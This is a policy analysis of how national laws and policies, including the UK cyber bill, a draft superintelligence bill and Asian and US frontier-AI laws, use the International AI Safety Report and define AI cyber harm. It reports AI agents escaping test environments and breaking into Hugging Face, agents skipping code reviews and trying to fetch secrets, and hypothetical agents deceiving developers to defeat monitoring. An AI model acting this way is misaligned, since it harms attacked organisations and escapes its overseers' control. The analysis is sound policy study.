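Peers debated superintelligent AI again on 29 January. According to the transcript, *Superintelligent AI* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record, one speaker supported a warning by citing a December 2025 report by "our own UK AI Security Institute". Two others raised AI's cyber capabilities. The minister replied that the government was monitoring the risks closely and pointed to its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. The code is meant to protect AI systems and the organisations that make and use them, and does not address what attackers can do with AI.

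The government gave a similar reply to a written question on AI and cybersecurity, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. It listed existing law on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, a voluntary code for companies that sell software, and a technical standard it had helped develop for securing AI models.

By November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was himself warning about AI. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he relied on AISI's research, including its finding that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five. AISI had also written to him on 29 November. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he also said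 the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The NCSC's annual review gives ministers another domestic source. Attackers' use of AI had not enabled any new class of attack in the 337 recent British incidents the agency dealt with, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK. A minister can now use those incidents to make the point and has little reason to cite the International AI Safety Report for it.

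This preference is reasonable, because AISI's results are newer and its staff can brief ministers in person. But AISI is part of the British government, and foreign governments have no formal role in reviewing its findings. That could matter in 2027, when Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A country that distrusts British advice might find the International AI Safety Report more persuasive, because it has advisers from 29 countries.

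### A cyber bill with no AI in its definition

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update rules that since 2018 have required Britain's most critical services to protect their computer systems. In its factsheet, *Summary of the Bill*, the government describes the cyber risks as "threats like hacking, malware, ransomware, and data breaches". Its example is an attacker who gets remote access to an organisation's control system through a phishing email.

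This definition applies whether a person or an AI system does the hacking, so it won't go out of date as AI improves. But, as PauseAI UK pointed out, the tests for a serious incident measure only its effects, such as how many users lost a service, for how long and over what area. If two hospitals suffered the same unusual failure because they used the same AI model, the regulator might record two ordinary incidents and miss the connection.

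In 2024, attackers hit Synnovis, a company that runs pathology laboratories for several London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations, and one patient's death was attributed to the long wait for blood test results. On 5 February 2026, Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, gave these figures to the committee of MPs examining the bill, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*. The attack supported the case for a new category of "critical suppliers", companies that essential services depend on and that regulators could bring under the law one by one.

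Some lawmakers wanted the bill to deal with AI directly. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reports that senior lawmakers thought the bill did not effectively incorporate AI. In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not endorse it.

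Ministers preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators. On 16 June, the day the bill went through its remaining stages in the Commons, a minister told peers that these regulators were best placed to know the risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. On 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face, the government told the Lords that the bill would cover large data centres, companies that control electricity flows to smart appliances, and medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT. Westminster Brief also has that transcript. None of these categories covers AI developers as such.

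### After Hugging Face

The attack changed the debate in a way the report had not, and peers proposed writing AISI into law as a scientific authority. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to put AISI's powers into law, which Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* traces to recent incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Baroness Kidron's proposal, in a UK Parliament amendment paper, would have made some digital service providers follow AISI's guidance. Clement-Jones revived the idea of emergency shutdown powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

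Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary. ITPro's *Reports* quotes him as saying that the government should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism". Early in September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). They were treating these powers separately from changes to the cyber bill that would widen the test for reporting an incident.

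On 12 October, Narayan told AI companies not to release any system whose risks they could not adequately control. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would also look at how organisations could report near misses.

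In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also feared that any duty to report incidents would fall on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, rather than on the AI companies.

A week later, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules and an industry consultation will follow. Two critics read the new provisions very differently.

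In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that ministers would get very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She wrote that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier. She worried that this would delay British access to the best models, which defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. Unequal access for defenders was also one of the two conditions for AI favouring attackers in the report's January 2025 edition.

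In *Cyber security*, written in late November after MPs had debated the changes, Miller said he thought the provisions were too weak. The new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. It doesn't cover near misses, which companies can choose whether to report. At his own company, HelmGuard, agents had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. HelmGuard probably has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring, but the gap he describes is real. In January, PauseAI UK had asked for a duty to report near misses like these if they involved a new type of failure.

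Smith and Miller may both be partly right. The bill could apply to many companies, but the event that triggers the AI clause is quite specific.

"Loss of oversight or control" is the nearest thing in the bill to a definition of AI-related cyber harm, and it covers fewer events than it may seem to. If a criminal directs an AI agent to steal a hospital's patient records and the agent does what he wants, nobody has lost control of it. The AI clause would probably not apply, although the hospital might still have to report the theft as an ordinary incident. The clause would fit much better if an AI company's test agent broke into the hospital by accident. It seems to describe what happened at Hugging Face, but in most of the attacks in the report's cyber chapter, the AI does what the attacker wants.

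It is also hard to say when oversight has been lost. Parliament's science office, POST, says AI agents are "given a goal, authority, and autonomy to act without human operators", so some absence of oversight is the reason for using them. When Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. The detailed rules may settle this, but the bill had not become law by early December 2026.

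### The superintelligence bill

Sobel introduced a separate private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. It would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, but this one contains the most explicit British definition of AI hacking ability.

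ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists "cybersecurity attack capability" among the skills that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence. The draft defines this as the ability "to independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure". A system acts independently if a person's role is nominal, is limited to supplying resources or carrying out the system's instructions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the important steps. The final bill may differ in places, though its definition of superintelligence matches the draft's almost word for word.

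The draft does not cite the International AI Safety Report. Its wording resembles the phrase about unauthorised access that PauseAI UK took from the January 2025 edition, but that would be a fifth-grade use at best. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because British law has used the term "unauthorised access" for hacking since the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Recent incidents are more likely influences. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says that the bill followed several cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and gives Hugging Face and Anthropic's own breaches as examples.

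The draft also handles dual use badly. It would treat anyone who deliberately does work designed to improve an AI system's independent hacking ability as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. An intention to produce benefits would be no defence. Read literally, the offence would cover a security company that trained a model to test hospital networks, with the hospitals' permission, so that the hospitals could fix flaws before attackers found them. The International AI Safety Report had warned about this kind of restriction in January 2025.

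The International AI Safety Report could still be used in one place. Before setting precautions for developers, the minister would have to consider "the best available scientific and technical evidence". The report would be an obvious source, although the minister would probably turn to AISI's latest results first.

### Canada

Canada contributed a lot to the report, mainly through Bengio and Mila, but that doesn't show that Canadian lawmakers use it. Britain played a larger role, and even there ministers haven't quoted the report on hacking.

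Canada's cyber agency joined the NCSC and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United States to advise organisations on adopting AI agents. According to *Regulatory Outlook*, a newsletter from the law firm Osborne Clarke, agents share familiar risks with other software, such as weak access controls, but can also act unpredictably or misread instructions. The guidance would help a hospital choose and supervise an AI assistant, for example, but it does not define what counts as a cyberattack by AI.

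Any grade for Canada would be a guess until someone checks the federal AI strategy, the reports of parliamentary committees that have studied AI, and publications by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

### Australia

Australia's industry department runs the web pages that summarise the report. The pages cover AI risk in general, don't reach the third grade and don't create a legal definition of cyber harm.

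Australia's AI Safety Institute follows the voluntary British model, according to ITPro. A voluntary scheme can work without a legal definition of a harmful cyberattack, so Australia has had less need to write one than California or the EU. It is unclear whether the institute or the government's National AI Plan relies on the report.

According to Tech.eu, the Australian government was among the organisations that OpenAI's agents took "unauthorised" actions against in 2026. An Australian parliamentary hearing that year dealt with an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The hearing was a natural place to bring up the International AI Safety Report, though a witness who did so would add only a fourth-grade use. The report's passages on loss of control would be the most relevant.

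Australia's recent healthcare breach has already had some influence in London. In his October speech, Narayan warned that a similar major cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable", ITPro reports.

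## Do Asian countries and Brazil cite it?

Japan cites the report in official guidance for companies that develop or supply AI systems, but the guidance names only the Interim Report of May 2024 and doesn't tie it to hacking. This is a third-grade use, and no stronger one has turned up in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, China or Brazil. South Korea has an official translation, which publicises the report much as Australia's web pages do. In the other four countries, the known links are mostly people who worked on the report or praised it, but the laws and guidance that could show whether those countries cite it have not been checked.

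### Japan's guide to testing AI systems

Japan has its own AI Safety Institute, AISI Japan, which is separate from the British AISI. In September 2024 it published *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.01版）* (2024), a non-binding guide to checking whether an AI system is safe. The guide builds on Japan's AI guidelines for business and adds points from American, British and Singaporean documents. A summary of the latest version, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）概要* (2026), names five such documents. Two are American, two are Singaporean, and the fifth is the Interim Report, which the institute labels as British.

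Cyberattacks come up twice in the 2024 guide. In the section on harmful output, testers enter data designed to draw out information that could help with "cyberattacks, terrorism and other crimes" or with weapons of mass destruction. The system passes if it refuses or leaves the information out. In the section on data quality, developers check that their data doesn't contain such information. Neither item has a source beside it. A table in the 2026 summary marks which of the guide's ten original topics each foreign document touches on, but it gives no page numbers. The institute may have taken its cyber items from the Interim Report, from one of the other documents, or from common sense.

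The refusal test also proves little, because attackers can keep trying after one refusal, as the second Key Update pointed out. The institute does cover deliberate attacks on AI systems in a separate guide to red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it.

A bigger limitation is that the 2024 guide mainly covers an AI system's direct effects on its end user and leaves effects on the rest of society for further study. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware and attacks a hospital with it, the criminal is the end user. The hospital and its patients fall outside the guide's main scope, although the refusal test would help them a little.

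The institute revised the guide on 7 July 2026 to cover AI agents. Its staff went through 34 publications, extracted more than 200 descriptions of risks, and added a new category called "observation and control". Testers now check whether someone can observe and control an agent that deletes files or raises its own access rights, and whether the agent sends harmful requests to outside systems. Four days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The new checks apply to that incident much better than anything in the 2024 version.

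Yet the only edition the revised summary names is still the Interim Report, which has the weakest evidence on hacking of any edition. The 34 publications may include a later edition, but the summary doesn't list their titles. Perhaps the institute left its original list of sources unchanged when it added the material on agents.

### Japan's law and its two plans

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mostly about encouraging people to develop and use AI. An outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案の概要* (2025), gives four basic principles:

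- Japan should keep the ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- The methods of developing and using AI should be transparent and appropriate.
- Japan should cooperate with other countries and take a leading role.

None of them mentions cyberattacks. The Act leaves specific policies to a Basic Plan that the government must write, much as the EU's AI Act leaves particular risks to a code of practice. Any Japanese description of AI hacking would therefore probably be in the plan.

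The Cabinet approved Japan's first AI basic plan on 23 December 2025. In the draft, 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2025), the Cabinet Office lists technical errors first among the risks, then social harms such as discrimination and false information, and finally "cyberattacks and other security risks". It tells the police agency and the communications ministry to deal with crimes that misuse AI, including cyberattacks. The draft gives no source for the risk and does not cite the International AI Safety Report anywhere. It does, however, propose doubling AISI Japan's staff immediately, using as a yardstick the British AISI, which has about 200 people and provides most of the report's secretariat.

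The government had intended to revise the plan once a year, but did so after about six months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* dates a first draft of the revision to 19 June 2026 and reports that it stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks. The Cabinet adopted the new plan on 14 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* connects the change with rapid innovation, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Claude Mythos therefore seems to have changed Japanese policy on AI and hacking more than two editions of the International AI Safety Report did.

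The July draft, 内閣府's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), is much more specific about the danger. Early on, the Cabinet Office describes a concern that AI agents might autonomously find flaws in a system and build, carry out and correct an attack. This is close to the report's idea of an end-to-end autonomous attack. In a later chapter, the Cabinet Office states that the threat is already materialising, for example through autonomous AI attacks that discover unknown flaws.

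The first claim is about something that could happen and the second is about something that is already happening, but the plan gives no source for either. In February, Bengio and colleagues had found no report of such an attack, and the Cabinet adopted its plan six days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The second claim might be based on intelligence or on AI companies' accounts of what their models could find, or it might just be loosely worded. Readers of the plan can't tell which, and a footnote to the report would at least have shown them what public evidence there was.

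Under Project YATA-Shield, Japan's government will warn operators of critical infrastructure, start with extra work in the financial sector, and use advanced AI to look for flaws in its own important systems. AISI Japan will collect information on how good AI models are at hacking and run evaluations. The government also promises to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, so the law could still come to cover cyberattacks. If it does, the drafters will probably have AISI Japan's own results to cite, as British ministers cite results from their own institute.

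### South Korea translates the report

South Korea's AI Safety Institute released an official Korean version of the report on 4 March 2026, according to its announcement, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The institute's own experts translated it and took special care to keep the terminology consistent. This helps drafters, who can now take Korean terms for the report's ideas from an official text.

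The Korean version came out in March 2026, a month after the second edition, but it is a translation of the first, from January 2025. A legislator who read it at the time would have seen a milder judgement of cyber risks than the one in the second edition. The institute plans to translate the 2026 edition later.

The translators also added examples of South Korean law, policy and technology, which they took from members of a national AI safety consortium. A translation earns no grade on its own, because the five grades measure whether lawmakers put the report into law, and nobody has shown that South Korean lawmakers have done so.

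The announcement attributes the 2026 edition to the UK AISI, and AISI Japan labels the Interim Report as British. Japan and South Korea each have a member on the report's advisory panel, and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition. If even the safety institutes consider the report British, legislators in Tokyo and Seoul may well see little reason to prefer it to research from their own agencies.

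### How South Korean officials describe AI attacks

South Korea's main AI law is the AI Basic Act, overseen by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Like Japan's Act, it provides for a master plan, and it also sets up a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Parliament amended it in December 2025, and in May 2026 the ministry proposed matching changes to its enforcement decree. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the first two were a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI and a way to identify AI products that should get priority in public purchasing, neither of which concerns hacking. The wording of the Act's definitions and of the decree has not been checked, so neither is graded.

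South Korean officials name AI attacks in their cybersecurity policy. The Presidential Council's roadmap of 25 February 2026 (국가인공지능전략위원회, *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, 2026) opens with the arrival of very fast, large-scale cyberattacks based on AI and cloud computing. It then lists the damage of 2025, when the country had 2,383 reported intrusions, up 26.3% from 1,887 the year before. The cases it names include breaches at the phone companies SKT and KT and the online retailer Coupang. Hackers also got into government networks.

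The figures come from KISA, the national internet security agency, and cover intrusions of every kind, without showing how many involved AI. Someone who skims the first page could easily conclude that AI caused the 26.3% rise, which is the kind of inference Bengio and colleagues warned against. A citation of the report would have been most useful here.

The council's remedy, however, fits the report's account of dual use quite well. The council wants the government to work with "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that the owners can fix them, and to set up a system for reporting, repairing and disclosing what they find. This encourages defensive hacking, which Britain's draft superintelligence bill does not do.

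KISA and the science ministry also predicted in a joint outlook for 2026 that AI-based attacks would begin in earnest. The law firm Hwawoo summarised the outlook for clients in *2026년 기업 보안의 핵심 키워드는 '자율형 AI 대응'과 '이사회 책임 강화'* (2026) and expected autonomous agents, which decide and act by themselves, to become a central issue for company security that year. That was a good forecast, and a bolder one than the "cannot yet" in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Hwawoo also told companies to prepare for fines of up to 10% of revenue after serious incidents. Those fines apply whether or not the attacker used AI.

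One South Korean text resembles the report more closely, but it isn't official. *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석* (노, 유 et al., 2024), a review of AI risks for the Software Policy & Research Institute, starts its case studies with malicious use and then malfunctions, the first two of the report's three categories of risk. A ministry fund paid for the review, but it opens with a notice that its contents are the researchers' personal views and may differ from the ministry's. It came out in November 2024, so it could have drawn only on the Interim Report. Unless its references turn out to include the Interim Report, the resemblance is fifth-grade evidence at most, and even a citation would show only what four researchers had read.

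### Singapore: the same people in another room

The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety that grew out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, shares many people with the report. It lists eight planning committee members (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), at least four of whom also worked on the January 2025 edition of the report: Bengio as chair, and Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang as advisers. Of the five people who coordinated the writing of the *Consensus*, Sören Mindermann gave the report as one of his affiliations, and Stephen Casper is in the writing group of the report's 2026 edition.

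Two more of the coordinators came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency whose official sat on the report's panel in January 2025. Even so, the consensus is a research agenda, not government policy. All the contributors took part as individuals, and their views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers. A citation of the report in the consensus would show only that the report's writers thought well of their own work.

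The main source for Singapore's official view of AI hacking is the Cyber Security Agency's guidance on AI. I have not checked its wording or sources, so I have not graded Singapore. Singapore's influence on its neighbours is clearer, because two of the five foreign documents that Japan's guide draws on are Singaporean testing and governance frameworks.

### India: praise, but not about hacking

India hosted the summit for which the second edition was written, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote a foreword to that edition. He said the report highlights practical approaches to safety, including model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and should help policymakers and others "shape national strategies". He also called for fair access to computing power and data. He listed labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power among AI's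 wider impacts, but didn't mention cyberattacks.

The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report quotes a statement by Vaishnaw that repeats most of the foreword word for word, so the two count as one instance of India praising the report. The release also lists criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks among the main findings, but the office wrote that summary, not the minister.

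Vaishnaw's foreword is weaker evidence than a citation would be, because ministers write forewords to support a publication, and his doesn't use any of the report's findings to explain an Indian rule or policy. His remark that risk management still lacks quantitative benchmarks is the most relevant to defining cyber harm, since any threshold for hacking ability needs a number. India's AI Governance Guidelines and the summit's documents would be better evidence, but whether they name cyberattacks or cite the report has not yet been checked.

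### China and Brazil

The British government's website carries a Chinese executive summary of the January 2025 edition, *先进人工智能安全国际科学报告* (2025). The Chinese title means "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", which was the Interim Report's English name. The Japanese guide also uses the old name because it cites the Interim Report. Searching Chinese or Japanese documents only for the current title could therefore miss citations.

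Chinese scientists have helped with the report from the beginning. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on the panel for the Interim Report, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers on both full editions. China still had a panel member in 2026.

None of this shows what Chinese rules contain. The official texts to check are the two versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and a citation in either would be a third-grade use. Chinese research bodies have also written frameworks for the risks of the most advanced models. A citation there may be easier to find, but it would be evidence of use by researchers, many of whom already know the report's writers. The cyber wording and sources of these documents have not been checked.

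Brazil is in the same position. André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, of the University of São Paulo, was on the panel for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in 2024, and Teresa Ludermir, of the Federal University of Pernambuco, was a senior adviser in 2026. Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338, dates from 2023, so its original text can't cite a report that first appeared in May 2024. Later versions of the bill and later committee reports could, and a citation in a committee report would be a second-grade use, like the one in California. I have not checked the bill's wording on cyberattacks or its committee reports.

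### The six countries by grade

"Unchecked" in this table means that nobody should count the entry as a "no".

| Country | Is cyberattack named as an AI harm? | Source given | Use of the report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, in both drafts of the Basic Plan and in the safety institute's guide; not in the Act's basic principles | None | The guide names the Interim Report as a general source, not specifically on hacking | Third |
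| South Korea | Yes, in the Presidential Council's roadmap; AI Basic Act and decree unchecked | KISA for total intrusions, none for AI's share | Official translation of the 2025 edition | None so far |
| Singapore | Unchecked | Unchecked | Shared contributors to the *Singapore Consensus*, a research text | None so far |
| India | Not in the minister's foreword; guidelines and summit documents unchecked | Unchecked | General praise at the 2026 launch | None so far |
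| China | Unchecked | Unchecked | Panel member and advisers | None so far |
| Brazil | Unchecked | Unchecked | Panel member and adviser | None so far |

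## Do legal definitions of cyber harm fit the report's evidence?

The EU's code fits the evidence fairly well, but the California and New York laws fit it badly. Most of the International AI Safety Report's findings on hacking concern people who attack with AI's help, but the two state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The AI clause in Britain's cyber bill is about agents that escape control, a kind of accident that no section of the report quite describes.

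The conclusions here about how each text would apply to a case are inferences from its wording, not rulings by a court or regulator.

### What a drafter can take from the report

A definition of AI cyber harm has to specify who carries out the attack, whether the ability to do harm is enough, how much help from AI counts, how severe the harm must be, which targets matter, and whether defensive work is exempt.

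The report is most informative about who carries out attacks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues distinguish between AI that assists with separate tasks, "semi-autonomous" operations in which people step in only at critical decision points, and fully autonomous attacks. They call collaboration between people and AI "the dominant paradigm" in both research and practice. People set the strategy, break the operation into manageable tasks and take over when the AI makes a mistake. In the first Key Update, Bengio likewise named people working with AI as the main near-term threat. But neither text identifies the point at which an attack becomes the AI's rather than the person's. Bengio and colleagues list liability for harm done by AI agents among the challenges for policymakers but don't discuss it further.

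The evidence also favours rules that apply before any harm happens. Any rise in attacks is hard to trace to AI, so a law that took effect only after proof of AI's overall effect might not take effect for a very long time.

The 2026 edition reports studies of uplift (how much AI helps people do a task) in its chapter on biological and chemical weapons but not in its cyber chapter. RAND's hacking trial came later, and its results were inconclusive. No edition offers a legal test of uplift, such as how large a gain makes AI's contribution "material".

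The cyber chapter has no damage figure, casualty threshold or compute threshold. Its percentages, such as the 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, mostly measure attacks or stolen data, not injuries or money. Nothing in the chapter would help a legislator choose between a threshold of 50 victims and one of 100. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amending act on the New York State Senate website sets it at "more than fifty".

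The EU's code and the International AI Safety Report use the term "systemic risk" differently. The code lists cyber offence as a systemic risk, which in EU law means a risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. The report uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, and puts cyberattacks under malicious use. A footnote in the report explains the difference, but a drafter in a hurry could easily miss it.

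The report gives examples of targets but no list that lawmakers could copy into a statute. The cyber chapter mentions data breaches, ransomware and critical infrastructure, and the section on loss of control names energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as critical environments. The report also warns against broad restrictions on defensive work, but offers no wording to distinguish a security test from a break-in. For that, drafters would probably do better to borrow the idea of authorisation from ordinary hacking law.

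The people who wrote the four texts filled these gaps in different ways.

| | California and New York | EU code | UK cyber bill, AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The model, with no meaningful human supervision | Anyone the model helps | An AI agent outside oversight or control |
| Ability or harm | Foreseeable risk of harm | Risk that the model enables attacks | An incident that has happened |
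| How much AI must contribute | "Materially contribute" | "Significantly" lower barriers or raise impact | Loss of oversight or control must cause the incident |
| Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | "Large-scale" and "sophisticated", with no figures | Detailed rules to follow |
| Target | Any | Any, including critical systems | Services the bill regulates |
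| Exemption for defenders | None | None in the definition | Detailed rules to follow |

California's law has exemptions, but none for defenders. They cover information that is publicly available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A federal agency that lawfully hacked a foreign network with a frontier model would be exempt. A security company testing a hospital's defences would have to rely on the severity threshold or argue that a test isn't a "cyberattack", a word the law doesn't define.

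### A gang that lets AI do most of the work

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a group of hospitals. The model does 80–90% of the work, as in the intrusion Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. People choose the hospitals, approve each move deeper into the network, and decide when to lock the systems and demand money. Sixty patients suffer serious injuries and the damage passes $1 billion, so the attack meets the severity threshold in every text.

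California's law probably doesn't cover the attack. The model must have acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and people made the most important decisions. Classifying the attack as extortion or theft wouldn't change this, because the same condition applies to those crimes.

A regulator could argue that "conduct" can refer to part of an attack. If the model spent six hours moving through the network between two approvals, perhaps those six hours were a cyberattack without supervision. This reading is possible, but almost any attack with an AI agent would then be "unsupervised" for some stretch of time, and the word "meaningful" would add very little to the definition.

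The clause on a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" might also apply, though it seems a poor fit. The gang may well have got round the developer's safeguards, but in that case the gang evaded control, not the model, which did what its user wanted.

The phrase "single incident" causes a further problem. Much of the report's concern is that AI lets attackers work faster and at greater scale. If the gang hit 40 clinics one after another and did $30 million of damage to each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold. Whether the attacks met it would depend on whether the whole campaign counted as one incident.

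Hacking a hospital is a crime with or without AI, but the gap matters because SB 53 regulates developers. If the risk of such an attack isn't "catastrophic", a large developer's published safety framework doesn't have to address it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but they probably wouldn't have to report this attack.

The answer is the same for New York, because its act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act has therefore dropped its distinctive "probable consequence" test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then Anthropic's account of the intrusion had been public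 for four months and the report's second edition for seven weeks, so New York's legislators, unlike California's, could have known about the intrusion.

The EU's code easily covers the gang, because its test is whether a model enables large-scale sophisticated attacks, however closely people supervise them. The model would have lowered the barriers to entry if the gang were beginners, and would probably have increased the impact if they were experts. The code's weakness is that it is voluntary and each company sets its own capability levels.

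Britain's bill would probably treat the attack as an ordinary incident, since the gang never lost control of the model.

The American result also depends on how closely the criminals supervise the model, which has little to do with the harm. If the gang typed one instruction to a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and came back the next day, the attack would probably fall within California's definition, even if the damage to the hospitals were the same.

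Investigators may also struggle to find out how much attention the attackers paid to what the AI was doing. A developer can check its logs if the attackers used its servers, but it has no such logs if they downloaded the model and ran it themselves. After the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the government could not or would not say whether AI had helped people or acted alone.

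### An agent that attacks by accident

Now suppose an AI company is testing how well its agents can hack. One agent leaves the test environment and breaks into the same hospitals, causing the same injuries and damage, and the company finds out a week later.

This time California's law almost certainly applies. Nobody meaningfully supervised the attack, and the agent probably evaded its developer's control too. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it applies even though the model was still in testing. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. New York's definition gives the same result.

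| | Gang directs the model | Agent attacks during a test |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not covered | Covered |
| New York | Probably not covered | Covered |
| EU code | Covered as cyber offence | Covered, probably as loss of control |
| UK cyber bill | Ordinary incident only | Covered by the AI clause |

The EU's code fits the accident less well than it fits the gang. Its entry on cyber offence is about what a model enables others to do, and the accident involves no malicious person. The code lists loss of control as a separate risk, and a company would more naturally assess the accident under that risk.

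The accident has no obvious place in the report, because the cyber chapter covers malicious use and nobody at the testing company was malicious.

The section on loss of control doesn't fit either. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so it doesn't apply when a company can shut its agents down once it notices them, however much harm they have done. The report separates these severe scenarios from AI systems that merely behave in unintended ways, and refers readers to its section on reliability for the latter.

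That section is the closest match. It explains that AI agents can cause harm before a person can step in, and that mistakes can spread when several agents work together. But its examples include an agent that exposes a user's private photo and systems that fail to share resources. These are failures of competence, whereas a test agent that breaks into a hospital performs its task well but on the wrong target. A lawmaker who looked up "cyberattacks" in the 2026 edition would not find this risk, even though AI agents did something similar to Hugging Face five months later.

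The difference between these terms could matter in court. Under SB 53, developers must report a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, but the law doesn't define the phrase. The accident might not count as loss of control under the report's 2026 meaning. It clearly would under the much looser meaning that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used when it summarised the 2025 edition for legislators, which covers models that "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer".

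A smaller accident might not have to be reported. If an agent broke into a company during a test, injured nobody and did $5 million of damage, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident would not apply, because they depend on injury or catastrophe. The fourth applies only if the model deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis, some categories of incident were narrowed to events that result in actual harm, as one of the changes made to satisfy opponents. So the definition covers autonomous attacks, but the reporting rule could miss early warnings of them.

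### Why the wording is so narrow

The California committee justified the definition by marginal risk. It argued that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting" and could therefore commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not. On this view, a criminal who directs an AI model is only using a better tool.

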